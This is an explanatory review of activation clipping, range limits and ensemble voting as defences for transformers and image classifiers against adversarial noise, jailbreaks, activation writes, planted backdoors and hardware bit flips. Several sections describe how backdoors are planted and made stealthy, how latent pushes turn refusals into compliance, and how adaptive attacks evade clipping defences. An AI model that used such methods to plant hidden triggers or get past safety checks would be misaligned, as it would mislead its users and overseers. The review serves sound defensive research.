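# Activation bounds and ensemble checks as safeguards against large internal shifts in transformers

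## What activations are and how far they can be pushed

Transformers are the neural networks behind today's large language models and many image classifiers. A transformer turns its input into lists of numbers, passes them through a stack of layers and computes its output from the last one. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations. On ordinary inputs, activations stay within a fairly stable range. Some inputs, and some accidents, push them well outside that range, which can make the output badly wrong. For example, a classifier may mislabel an image, or a chatbot may answer a request its developers trained it to refuse.

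Researchers have proposed two broad kinds of safeguard. An activation bound is a rule that keeps an activation inside a set range. The simplest, clipping, replaces a value outside the range with the nearest value inside it. An ensemble combines or compares several predictors, in the hope that a disturbance that causes an error in one will not affect the others. Whether bounds can work depends on how activations shift and how far they must shift to do damage. An ensemble's effectiveness depends on whether its members fail on the same inputs.

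### Inside a transformer

A language model first cuts text into tokens, each a word, a piece of a word or a single character. An embedding layer swaps every token for a vector of d numbers; in Llama-3.1-8B, a widely studied open model, d is 4,096. This vector is the start of the token's residual stream, which runs through the whole network. Each layer contains two blocks. The attention block brings in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward block then processes each token separately. Neither block overwrites the stream. Each computes a vector and adds it. Following *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), and writing h for the stream as it enters a layer, the steps are:

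a = Attention(Norm(h)), then h′ = h + a

m = FeedForward(Norm(h′)), then the next layer receives h′ + m

After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for every token in its vocabulary and uses those scores to choose the next token.

Because the updates add up, anything that enters the stream early stays available to every later layer unless a block cancels it. Attention can also copy it into other tokens' streams. *LayerRoPE* (2026) describes several newer designs that split the single stream into parallel ones or replace it.

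"Norm" in the equations stands for normalisation, a rescaling of each block's input. The version most common in current language models divides a vector by its root mean square, the square root of the average of its squared coordinates. *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers* (2026) gives the formula as

Norm(x) = γ ⊙ x / √(‖x‖²/d)

where ‖x‖ is the length of x and γ is a list of multipliers, one per coordinate, that the network learns in training. Layer normalisation, an older variant, also subtracts the average of the coordinates first.

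### Size and direction

Normalisation removes changes in a vector's length but not changes in its direction. For example, in a stream with four coordinates and every multiplier set to 1, normalisation leaves (1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged and turns (10, 10, 10, 10) into (1, 1, 1, 1). A block that reads the stream therefore receives the same input in both cases.

Adding 10 to the last coordinate of (1, 1, 1, 1) gives (1, 1, 1, 11), which has a root mean square of about 5.57 and normalises to roughly (0.18, 0.18, 0.18, 1.98). This restores the original length, but the direction has turned by 51 degrees, and the other three coordinates have shrunk to less than a fifth of their former value. Clipping the last coordinate to 2 before normalising gives about (0.76, 0.76, 0.76, 1.51), a turn of only 19 degrees. Normalisation therefore limits size but not direction, and clipping helps here because a single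 large coordinate caused the turn.

Clipping has no effect when every coordinate is within the limit. For example, changing (1, 1, 1, 1) to (1, 1, 1, −1) turns the vector by 60 degrees, but every coordinate stays within a limit of 2.

Size still matters in the stream itself, since normalisation acts only on the copy that each block reads. Suppose a block adds (0, 0, 0, 1). If the stream is (1, 1, 1, 1), the addition turns it by 19 degrees. If the stream is (10, 10, 10, 10), the same addition turns it by a little over 2 degrees, so later layers have less effect on the direction of a stream that has grown large. Some growth is normal. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) reports that the stream tends to lengthen with depth whenever the updates point partly in its current direction, and that a block cannot adjust to a token whose stream is unusually long, because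 normalisation has discarded that information. Because the stream's length changes with depth, a limit that suits one layer may be far too tight or too loose for another. Trained networks also contain massive activations, a few values orders of magnitude above the rest, which any bound has to allow for.

Ordinary typos can turn activations a long way. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) replaced letters in 100 prompts with their neighbours on the keyboard and compared the activations before and after in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. At the token with the typo, the vector turned by 43 to 56 degrees on average, while its length hardly changed. A turn by an angle θ moves the tip of a vector by 2 sin(θ/2) times its length, which is 73% to 94% of the length for these angles. About ten tokens later, less than 15% of the turn remained. Typos of this kind rarely change how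 a model interprets a request, so a large shift can be harmless. A limit on vector length would not have detected this one.

### Where the shifts come from

Crafted inputs are the best-known source of large internal shifts. An attacker searches for the input change that does the most damage, such as altering a few pixels of an image or appending an odd string of tokens to a prompt. A jailbreak is a crafted prompt that gets a language model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. The attacker changes only the input, and the network itself produces the shift.

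Direct writes alter the activations themselves. Anyone who runs an open model on their own hardware can do this. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, pointed out two less obvious routes. Some retrieval systems encode documents as vectors and insert them next to the prompt without converting them to tokens, and some models that accept images insert encoded pictures the same way. Whoever controls the documents or pictures has some control over the activations. Hardware faults can also change activations accidentally. In a common 16-bit number format, flipping a single bit can turn 0.5 into 32,768.

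Developers also change activations on purpose. In steering, they add a fixed vector to the stream to make a model more cheerful or more cautious, for example. The side effects can be large. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that, in tests on six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, steering raised the success rate of simple jailbreaks by up to 57 percentage points in some cases and lowered it by up to 50 in others. In one 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, steering towards "self-awareness" raised the rate from 4% to 42%. The vector's direction seems to matter most, since *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports no correlation between how well a steering vector worked and how far apart it set the two groups of examples used to build it.

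An attacker who can slip examples into the training data can plant a trigger, also called a trojan or backdoor, by training the network to react to a chosen pattern, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) lists this as one use of data poisoning and notes that a small number of crafted examples is enough. The network behaves normally until the pattern appears. Bounding activations can defend against this only if the pattern drives some of them to unusual values.

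The last source is drift in ordinary use, without an attacker or a fault. Typos can shift activations briefly, and over a long conversation a chatbot's activations may gradually move away from those of its usual character.

Judging a safeguard against any of these takes at least two numbers. Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs that nobody has tampered with, and robust accuracy is accuracy on inputs altered by an attack, whose strength must be stated. If a classifier labels 90 of 100 untouched images correctly and an attack makes it mislabel 50 of those 90, its clean accuracy is 90% and its robust accuracy is 40%. *MixAT* (2025) defines attack strength formally for language models as a radius ε, with a larger ε meaning a stronger attack. The attacker may add any perturbation no larger than ε to the embeddings, and picks the one that makes the unwanted answer most probable. Even at a fixed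 ε, a measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on the true value, because a better search might have found perturbations that cause more errors.

The most informative test is an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026), for instance, used reinforcement learning to train a new attacker against each combination of model and defence. Without such a test, a defence may look strong only because it hides the direction in which an attack should search, a failing known as gradient masking.

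### Fort's experiments on direct writes

Fort's paper, from December 2023, was an early attempt to measure how much control a direct write gives. Fort picked a random string of tokens as context and another random string as the target. An optimiser then adjusted a perturbation, added to the vectors of the first a tokens just after the embedding layer, until the model continued the context with exactly the target, or until 300 steps had passed. Short targets were easy and long ones impossible. The length at which the success rate fell to one half is t_max, and it grew in proportion to the number of tokens under the attacker's control:

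t_max = κa

The slope κ is the number of output tokens that one token's worth of activations can determine. In EleutherAI's Pythia-1.4B, it was about 128.

Fort explained the law by counting bits. A token's vector has d coordinates of p bits each, so controlling it means controlling dp bits. Singling out one token from a vocabulary of V takes log₂V bits. The "attack resistance" χ is the number of bits the attacker must control for each bit of output they fix:

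χ = dp / (κ log₂V)

For Pythia-1.4B, the attacker controls 2,048 × 16 = 32,768 activation bits and determines 128.4 × 15.6 ≈ 2,005 output bits, so χ is about 16.3. A lower χ means the model is easier to control, and a χ of 1 would mean that each bit the attacker controls determines one bit of output. Since an output token also takes about 16 bits to specify, χ is roughly the number of 16-bit coordinates an attacker needs to dictate one token.

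| Model | Width d | Tokens dictated per attacked token (κ) | Attack resistance (χ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |
| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |

In the abstract, Fort calls χ "remarkably constant", at about 16 to 25. This describes the five Pythia models fairly well and the other three less well. Microsoft's Phi-1 and Phi-1.5 have the same width and number of parameters, but their χ values differ by almost a factor of two, so χ must depend on training as well as dimension.

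Distance between the attack and its target gave little protection. In Pythia-70M, the attack was not visibly weaker with up to 100 unrelated tokens in between, and after 2,000 tokens one attacked vector still controlled about 8 output tokens. Restricting the attacker to real tokens helped far more. In the same model, Fort had to swap about 8 input tokens to force a single output token, whereas directly changing one twenty-fourth of a token's activations was enough. Fort concluded that tokenisation is in effect a strong defence because it leaves the attacker so few options.

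Fort did not limit the size of the perturbations and left size-limited attacks to future work. With steps of about 0.1 per coordinate, the optimiser could move a coordinate about 30 units from its starting value in 300 steps. The experiments therefore show what an unrestricted write can do. They do not show how much of that control an activation bound would have removed.

### Later tests, with and without a size limit

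Later work supports the linear law in Fort's formula better than it supports the constant. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) placed trainable vectors in front of a text and optimised them until the model reproduced it, again with no stated limit on the vectors' size. Capacity grew almost linearly with the number of vectors, though Llama-3.2-1B fell somewhat short of the line at 16. One vector could make Pythia-1.4B reproduce 139 tokens of random words and Llama-3.1-8B reproduce 792. In Fort's formula, these figures give a χ of about 15 for Pythia, close to Fort's own value, and about 5 for Llama. The comparison is loose, since Kuratov and colleagues allowed up to 5,000 optimisation steps and counted 99% accuracy as success, but it suggests that the newer model was easier to control, needing fewer bits of vector for each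 bit of output.

The 99% criterion is lenient because it scores each token as if all the previous ones were right. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) found that the remaining errors cluster on the first two tokens, after which free generation diverges from the target text. They therefore lengthened the target one token at a time and required perfect reproduction throughout. A single vector was still enough for Llama-3.1-8B to reproduce about 1,438 tokens of book text on average.

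An attacker can evidently use such a vector to force a long script on a model, but the vector also impairs much else that the model does. With one in front of the prompt, the model's score on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, fell from 62% to 41%, even though the original text was still there. On a test that required written answers, the score fell almost to zero, while a random vector in the same place did little harm.

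Making a model comply with a harmful request takes a much smaller change to its activations than dictating a thousand tokens. By 2024 researchers were training models with size-limited changes to their activations. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) cites Fort's result and extends attacks on the residual stream to models of up to 7 billion parameters. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) describes training a model to keep its behaviour steady under perturbations at several layers, with a separate limit on their length at each layer.

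*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, a 2026 paper on defending against jailbreaks, reports that successful attacks on embeddings barely changed the vectors' length or direction, even though the attacks were unrestricted. A bound on size would have caught very few of these attacks.

In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) searched for the most damaging pushes at one middle layer, limiting their size to 6% of the usual activation length. Without a push, the three small models they tested complied with 0%, 2% and 13% of direct harmful requests. Under the attack, they complied with 3%, 9% and 48%. Compliance never exceeded 12% under random pushes of the same size. The researchers also trained altered versions of these models that refused as reliably as the originals in normal use but had a hidden weakness to small pushes. When attacked, these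 versions complied with 54% to 86% of prompts.

A push of 6% can turn a vector of typical length by at most about 3.5 degrees. The typos that David and colleagues studied turned vectors by more than ten times as much and usually changed nothing of substance. The comparison is imperfect because a typo affects one token and its neighbours, while Jiang and colleagues could push at every position in the prompt. It still counts against any safeguard based only on the size of a shift, because a limit loose enough to allow ordinary writing would also allow the pushes that turned refusals into compliance. Bounds are easier to justify against disturbances that really are large, such as a flipped bit, or along directions already identified as dangerous.

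### Why a vote needs independent errors

Ensembles don't require choosing a limit. If five classifiers decide by majority vote and each is wrong on 10% of inputs, the majority is wrong on only about 0.9% of inputs when their errors are independent. But when they all err on the same inputs, the majority is wrong on 10%, no better than a single classifier.

Partial overlap is nearly as damaging. Suppose five voters are each wrong 10% of the time, and half of each voter's errors fall on the same 5% of inputs while the rest are independent. The majority is then wrong about 5.1% of the time, almost entirely because of the shared errors. Errors that always come in groups of exactly three are worse than complete agreement, because they make the majority wrong on one input in six, compared with one in ten for a single voter.

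An attacker tries to make the voters' errors overlap in this way and to raise each voter's error rate. Once each voter is wrong more than half the time, voting increases the error rate even if the errors are independent. For example, if each voter is wrong on 60% of inputs, the majority is wrong on 68%.

There is good reason to expect voters' failures to overlap under attack. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (2025) describes strings of tokens that work on many prompts and transfer between model architectures, so separately trained voters may fail on the same attack. In a single model, Fort found that one perturbation could force up to eight different contexts to continue with eight different targets, but with n contexts, the length the attacker could dictate in each fell to 1/n of the length possible with one. If several voters behave like several contexts,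 which Fort did not test, an attacker needs about five times the control to fool five of them, which makes the attack harder but not prohibitively so.

The problem is most severe for a self-ensemble, whose members use different layers of the same network. They share one residual stream, so a disturbance at the first layer can reach every member.

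## Clipping neurons against adversarial noise and planted triggers

Two early proposals for clipping individual neurons come from work on image classifiers before 2025. Nearly all of their tests used convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image and are an older design than the transformer. One puts the same fixed cap on every neuron to stop small changes in an image from growing as they pass through the network. The other learns many separate caps to disable a planted trigger.

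### The bounded ReLU

A neuron in these networks computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the sum through an activation function. The usual choice is the ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, however large they are. Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017), in *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, proposed using a version with a cap t:

f(x) = min(max(x, 0), t)

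Capping a neuron's activation at a value t was meant to defend against adversarial noise, a change to an image that a person would hardly notice but that makes a classifier mislabel it. The cap must be low enough to take effect but high enough to let useful signals through. For pixel values between 0 and 1, t was set to 1.

Their argument starts from how a perturbation can grow. If layer j enlarges any change it receives by at most a factor M_j, then a change Δx in the image alters the output F of a network with L layers by at most

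‖F(x) − F(x + Δx)‖ ≤ M₁ × M₂ × … × M_L × ‖Δx‖

Ten layers that each double a change can enlarge it 1,024 times. (Some researchers train transformers to keep this product small, which is a separate approach.) For a network with bounded units, Zantedeschi and colleagues gave a limit that does not depend on the weights:

‖F(x) − F(x + Δx)‖ ≤ t‖**1**‖

Here **1** is a vector with a 1 for every output, so its length is the square root of the number of outputs. They concluded that the cap makes a network more stable.

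This limit is weak because it follows only from the fact that every output lies between 0 and t, and it does not shrink when the perturbation shrinks. With ten classes and t = 1, it allows the output to change by √10, or about 3.16. Moving all of the classifier's confidence from one class to another changes the output by only √2, or about 1.41, so a network could satisfy the limit and still mislabel every image after an invisible change.

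Adversarial noise can also work without pushing any neuron up to its cap. The bounded ReLU is identical to the ordinary one between 0 and t, so changes within that range pass through unchanged. Suppose the next layer adds up 1,000 neurons, half with weight +1 and half with weight −1, and all have activations of about 0.5. Raising the first half by 0.01 and lowering the rest by 0.01 shifts the total by 10, yet no activation rises above about 0.51. A cap limits each neuron separately, so it can miss an attack that combines many small changes.

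Zantedeschi and colleagues first tested the cap on MNIST, a set of 70,000 handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Their main attack was the fast gradient sign method, which brightens or darkens every pixel by the same amount ε, depending on which change would increase the classifier's error. On MNIST with ε = 0.1, the cap raised a plain convolutional network's robust accuracy from 73.9% to 87.7%, but it lowered robust accuracy from 61.9% to 58.5% in a network with a shortcut that carried an early layer's output past several later ones. The remaining experiments used only the plain network, although the shortcut resembles a transformer's residual stream.

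The full defence combined the cap with training on images with added random noise, and most of the benefit seems to have come from the noise. When the researchers strengthened the attack in small steps until the label changed, accuracy was 74.0% with noise training alone and 69.6% with the cap as well, although the capped network needed slightly larger perturbations on average. They also measured how steeply the classifier's error rose with small changes to MNIST images. The figure was 0.061 for the undefended network, 0.024 with noise training and 0.075 with both, so adding the cap made the network more sensitive, contrary to the stability argument. On adversarial CIFAR-10 images crafted on another network, noise training alone did better than the combination against all five attacks, and the undefended network did better than both against three of the five.

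Carlini and Wagner broke the defence within months in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017). Their existing attack searches over many steps for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. Zantedeschi and colleagues had also reported accuracy against this attack, but with images crafted on a different, undefended network. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the defence from its description and ran the unmodified attack directly on it, succeeding every time. The cap alone raised the average size of the change needed from 2.04 to 2.14 on MNIST (about 5%) and from 0.56 to 0.58 on CIFAR-10 (about 4%). On MNIST, noise training alone raised it to 2.66, and adding the cap lowered it to 2.58.

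Gradient masking may explain part of the difference between these results and the 14-percentage-point gain against the simpler attack. A neuron at its cap has a gradient of zero, so a single-step attack gets no information through that neuron about how to change the pixels.

### Why triggers inflate activations

In BadNets, the simplest kind of backdoor, the attacker adds a small patch to some training images and labels them all as one target class. The trained network then assigns that class to any image with the patch.

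The patch only works on a picture of a cat if it outweighs everything in the picture that indicates a cat. *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the result as overfitting. The network learns to respond to the trigger with abnormally large activations, which produce an unusually large classification margin, the gap between the scores of the winning class and the runner-up. If the cat's features give "cat" a lead of 8 points over "aeroplane", a trigger that adds 20 points to "aeroplane" makes it win by 12. Capping the activations of the neurons that add those 20 points can restore the right answer.

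In *UNIT*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2024) saw this inflation in networks with eleven different backdoors. The 1% of neurons in one layer that mattered most for triggered images had much higher activations on 1,000 triggered images than on 1,000 clean ones. In a clean network, adding the same kind of patch made no visible difference.

### Learning the caps

The method that Wang and colleagues developed, MMAC, leaves the network's weights alone and inserts a cap after each layer except the last. If h is the vector of a layer's activations and z the vector of caps, the next layer receives

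h̄ = min(h, z)

with the minimum taken coordinate by coordinate. Neurons that apply the same filter at different places in the image share a cap.

The defender has a small set of clean images but does not know what the trigger looks like, or whether there is one. Writing f_c(x) for the original network's score for class c on image x, and f̄_c(x) for the clipped network's score, MMAC chooses the caps that minimise

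average of [f̄_c(x) − f_c(x)]² + λ × average of max over x′ of [f̄_c(x′) − max over k ≠ c of f̄_k(x′)]

The first average runs over the clean images and all classes, and keeps the clipped network's scores close to the original network's. The second runs over the classes. For each class c, an optimiser starts from random images and searches for the image x′ that gives c its greatest lead over every other class k. Lowering these leads limits how far any pattern, including an unknown trigger, can raise one class's score above the others. The weight λ rises while accuracy on the clean images stays above a set level, such as 95%, and falls when accuracy drops below it.

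The same idea yields a detector that works as a small ensemble of the clipped and unclipped networks. For each input, it computes how much the winning class's margin shrinks when the caps are on. A drop from 15 to 2 would be suspicious, while a drop from 6 to 5 would be normal. Wang and colleagues fitted a bell curve to the shrinkage on clean images and flagged any input whose shrinkage would occur by chance less than 0.5% of the time. The defender keeps the original network's answer for unflagged inputs. For flagged ones, the defender can refuse to answer or use the clipped network's best answer other than the original one.

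The table gives average results on CIFAR-10 as percentages. Attack success is the share of triggered images that the network assigns to the attacker's class.

| Trigger | Attack success: no defence | MMAC | With detector | Clean accuracy: no defence | MMAC | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch (BadNets) | 99.4 | 2.2 | 0.1 | 91.6 | 88.4 | 89.4 |
| Patch blended into the image | 95.1 | 4.0 | 1.2 | 91.6 | 88.2 | 90.0 |
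| Slight warping of the image | 96.3 | 4.2 | 2.7 | 90.9 | 88.0 | 87.0 |
| Different trigger for each image | 94.3 | 1.7 | 3.4 | 90.7 | 89.0 | 89.2 |
| Poisoned images with correct labels | 94.1 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 88.7 | 86.2 | 86.8 |
| Faint chessboard over the whole image | 99.3 | 26.2 | 0.5 | 91.3 | 87.9 | 89.1 |
| None | – | – | – | 91.4 | 87.5 | 89.0 |

Clipping lowers clean accuracy by 1.7 to 3.9 points, and the largest drop was in the network that had no backdoor. That drop matters because a defender who cannot tell whether a network is poisoned has to clip it.

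The chessboard is the exception because it changes each pixel by only 3 parts in 255 and raises activations just slightly above their clean values, so the caps have little to cut. Results also varied widely between networks, with a standard deviation of 36 points around the average of 26%. The detector did much better here, since it can detect a shrinking margin even when the clipped network still gives the wrong answer. But on a set of traffic signs, the chessboard succeeded 18% of the time with the detector in place.

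Tuning a cap for each neuron can work much better than setting all the caps by one fixed rule. In one test, Cheng and colleagues set every cap at the neuron's average activation plus a fixed number of standard deviations. At 3.5 standard deviations, clean accuracy was 90% and the attack still worked 20% of the time. Tightening the caps to 1.5 standard deviations reduced attack success to 4%, but clean accuracy fell to 40%. Their own method, UNIT, tunes a cap for each neuron until clean accuracy has fallen by about 2 points. It also reduced attack success to 4%, with clean accuracy at 91.6%. Over 14 backdoors on CIFAR-10, UNIT reduced average attack success from 98.4% to 3.2%.

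Across six backdoors, attack success averaged about 5.6% when outlying activations were clipped and 15.2% when they were set to zero. Some neurons respond to both the trigger and ordinary features, and clipping removes only their excess activation.

UNIT's calibration used 5% of the original training data, which a defender may not have. *PAD-FT*, a 2024 paper on a lightweight backdoor defence, describes learning the caps from images that the method itself selects as probably clean.

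### Triggers that keep activations ordinary

An attacker who controls training can try to install a backdoor whose activations stay under the caps. Wang and colleagues tested this with an attacker who knew their method and had the defender's clean images. The attacker alternated between computing the caps and retraining the network to make the trigger work with the caps in place, while penalising activations above them. At the heaviest penalty, the backdoor succeeded 53% of the time against MMAC, but the network's clean accuracy fell to 78% before any defence was applied, which a buyer might well notice. The detector kept attack success at or below 5.6% throughout.

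Cheng and colleagues tried a gentler adaptive attack that penalised the average difference between activations on clean and triggered images. The penalty shrank this difference to about one seventieth and lowered clean accuracy by only 1.4 points, yet UNIT still held attack success to about 1%. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because the attacker never trained against the caps. Both adaptive tests also used the BadNets patch, one of the easiest triggers to clip. An adaptive attack that used the chessboard trigger would have been a harder test.

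Newer triggers are harder to clip even without such tuning. With UNIT applied, one backdoor built to make clean and triggered images produce similar activations still succeeded 15% of the time, and 59% when the defender had only 50 clean images. Cheng and colleagues also acknowledge that UNIT falls short against two recent attacks that leave poisoned images correctly labeled, perhaps because these attacks shift activations very little.

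*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces an attack called Grond. Its trigger is a form of adversarial noise, limited to 8/255 per pixel in the main tests. After every round of training, the attacker finds the neurons that are unusually sensitive to their inputs and resets their weights to the layer's average. Repeating this spreads the backdoor over many neurons instead of concentrating it in a few. Against four defences that remove suspicious neurons, Grond succeeded an average of 92% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with 34% for BadNets.

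Xu and colleagues tested Grond against 17 defences, but not against activation clipping. It is reasonable to guess that Grond would defeat clipping, because a trigger that moves many neurons slightly would stay under the caps, as did the adversarial noise that defeated the bounded ReLU.

### Evidence from transformers

There appears to be no published test of neuron clipping in a current large language model against an attacker who designed the backdoor to evade it. The direct evidence comes from two smaller experiments. In one, Cheng and colleagues clipped the attention layers of a vision transformer with a BadNets backdoor, which reduced attack success from 100% to 5.8% and clean accuracy by 3.2 points. They did not try other triggers on this model, and they did not test an adaptive attack.

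*BadActs* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) limits neuron activations in BERT, an early transformer for text. These activations can be negative or positive, so each neuron needs both a lower and an upper limit. The method searches for the narrowest interval for each neuron that keeps accuracy on clean text nearly unchanged, and moves any activation outside the interval to the nearest end. To avoid altering ordinary text, it clips activations only when an unusually large share of them lie more than three standard deviations from their averages on clean text.

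This check ranked a triggered text as more suspicious than a clean one 95.8% of the time, compared with 86.1% for the best rival method. The tests covered four datasets and four kinds of trigger, including a particular writing style and a particular sentence structure. Yi and colleagues also report that the defence still worked when attackers restrained activations during training.

The closest test on current language models clips the features of a sparse autoencoder rather than neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a residual-stream vector as a combination of many features, few of them active at once. In *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) looked for features that behaved unusually on suspect inputs and reset them to their values in a reference model without the backdoor. On versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen with 7 to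 9 billion parameters, this usually cut attack success from above 90% to below 10%, though in the worst case it was still 28%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because, for each backdoor, the researchers reported the lowest attack success they could reach with little loss of accuracy. They did not test an adaptive attack.

The analysis also suggests that any cap could counter only some of a trigger's effects. In Gemma, one feature rose from about 0.5 to 14.1 when the trigger appeared, which a cap would limit, but another fell from about 13 to zero. Of the 60 features that contributed most to each backdoor, between 6 and 19 were suppressed in this way. A cap cannot restore a suppressed feature, and a lower limit would help only if that feature were almost never zero on clean text.

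Some backdoors in language models may be easier to stop by clipping. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) describes hiding one in an AI agent by rewriting neurons that have little effect on the output for ordinary inputs. If those neurons also stay near zero on clean data, calibration would give them very low caps, and clipping might stop the backdoor with little effect on normal performance. The paper discusses removing such neurons but leaves open whether that would eliminate the backdoor.

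## Range limits against hardware faults

Clipping is better suited to hardware faults than to backdoors or adversarial noise, because hardware faults occur at random and the most damaging ones usually produce enormous values. Radiation, heat or ageing components can flip a bit without lasting damage to the chip, which is called a soft error. In a processor, the flip corrupts the result of one calculation, which may be an activation. In memory, it may corrupt a stored weight, which then distorts every activation computed from it.

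Server memory usually carries error-correcting codes, extra bits that let it repair one flipped bit and detect two. These codes don't protect calculations and can't repair larger faults. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) cites Meta's 54-day training run for its largest Llama 3 model, which used 16,384 GPUs. Uncorrectable memory errors interrupted the run 72 times, or about once every 18 hours.

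### What a flipped bit does to a number

A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit s, eight exponent bits that encode a whole number e, and 23 fraction bits that encode a fraction f between 0 and 1. Except for some special cases, its value is

x = (−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × (1 + f)

For 0.5, the stored exponent e is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the leading zero raises e to 254 and the number to 2^127, about 1.7 × 10^38. Flipping the last fraction bit gives 0.50000006. Of the 32 possible single-bit flips, 31 leave the number between −0.5 and 1, inclusive.

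Suppose a layer's activations run from −6 to 8 on ordinary inputs, and a bit flip changes one of them from 0.5 to 1.7 × 10^38. Normalisation would then shrink every other coordinate to almost nothing. A range limit prevents this by replacing the huge value with 8, which reduces the error to 7.5. The limit doesn't catch the other 31 possible single-bit flips, but none of them changes the value by more than 1. Errors of that size seldom matter because each later neuron adds up many inputs, and networks tolerate small inaccuracies such as rounding.

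Ko and colleagues flipped random bits in Llama-3.2-1B's weights and activations, one bit position at a time. Flips in the sign and fraction bits did little harm until they affected about one bit in 100,000. Flips in the top exponent bit could be catastrophic at a rate of one in a trillion. At that rate, the average run contained 0.15 flips, yet accuracy still fell to roughly chance in one run in 100.

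### Ranger

Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2020), in *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*, introduced an early system of this kind, called Ranger, for convolutional networks. Most later systems follow the same three steps:

1. Run the network without faults on sample data, and record the smallest and largest output of each activation function. Chen and colleagues used 20% of the training data.
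2. Insert a check after each activation function. Use the same limits for any operation that follows it and cannot enlarge its values, such as taking the maximum of neighbouring outputs.
3. During use, clip any value outside the limits.

The extra checks in the second step matter when a fault occurs between two activation functions. Suppose the first function has a limit of 10, the second has a limit of 1,000, and a fault between them turns 2 into 1,026. Without a check in between, the second function outputs 1,000, whereas a check would keep the value to at most 10.

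Chen and colleagues tested Ranger on six image classifiers and two networks that steer a car, with 3,000 or 5,000 injected faults for each network. Each fault flipped one random bit in the output of one operation, excluding the final layer, where clipping does not help. With Ranger, the share of faults that made the classifiers mislabel an image fell from 14.92% to 0.44%. The share that caused a large steering error fell from 24.98% to 0.49% in one steering network and from 20.42% to 7.35% in the other. With two to five simultaneous flips, clipping reduced the error rate in two classifiers from 47.55% to 0.87%.

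Ranger did not lower accuracy on fault-free inputs. It increased arithmetic operations by 0.53%, but average running time rose by about 2.4%, from 9.41 to 9.64 milliseconds.

Tighter limits stop more faults but also alter more ordinary values. In a retrained steering network, Chen and colleagues lowered the limits from the largest recorded value to the 99.9th percentile. The share of faults that turned the steering more than 120 degrees off course fell from 2.23% to 0.27%. Without any faults, the root-mean-square steering error rose by 41%, though they describe the loss of accuracy as marginal.

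### Limits inside attention

Ranger does not check linear layers, which multiply their input by a matrix of weights and perform much of a transformer's computation. In an attention block, linear layers compute the queries and keys that determine which tokens the block attends to, and the values it copies from them.

In *Global Clipper*, Syed, Paulitsch and colleagues (2024) added range limits to the linear layers in the attention blocks of two object detectors, DINO-DETR and Lite-DETR. They performed about 3.3 million runs, including some on two convolutional detectors. Most runs flipped a single bit in an activation or a weight. The reported error rates count only flips in the sign and exponent bits, where flips do the most damage.

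In DINO-DETR, tested on a set of street scenes, 6.0% of activation faults caused a wrong detection. With Ranger the rate was about the same, at 6.3%, but limits in the attention blocks reduced it to zero. For weight faults, these limits reduced the rate from 7.0% to about 1%, and from 8.6% to about 3% on a second set of street scenes. Weight faults are probably harder to contain because one bad weight disturbs many activations, some of which stay within their limits.

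Syed and colleagues did not report the runtime overhead of range limits, but they found a way to lower it. Limiting only two of the four linear layers in each attention block reduced the error rate in one test from 12% to 1%, the same as limiting all four.

Roquet and colleagues developed MaxiMals (2024), which limits the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks in vision transformers. They reported that it added 5.61% to the running time.

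### Language models

In *FT2*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test on language models. They injected over 11 million faults into seven models with 1.5 to 7.6 billion parameters while the models answered factual questions and maths problems. Each fault flipped one random bit, two random bits or one exponent bit in the output of one linear layer. They counted an answer as wrong if it no longer contained the correct solution.

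Sun and colleagues' system, FT2, reduced the rate of wrong answers by 92.92% on average. In the worst case, exponent flips in the 2.7-billion-parameter OPT model, the rate fell from 9.79% to 0.27%. The team also rebuilt three earlier systems from their descriptions. Averaged over all tests, 2.83% of faults produced a wrong answer with Ranger, 2.61% with Global Clipper and 0.81% with MaxiMals, compared with 0.25% with FT2. FT2 added 3.42% to the running time on average and 8.91% at most.

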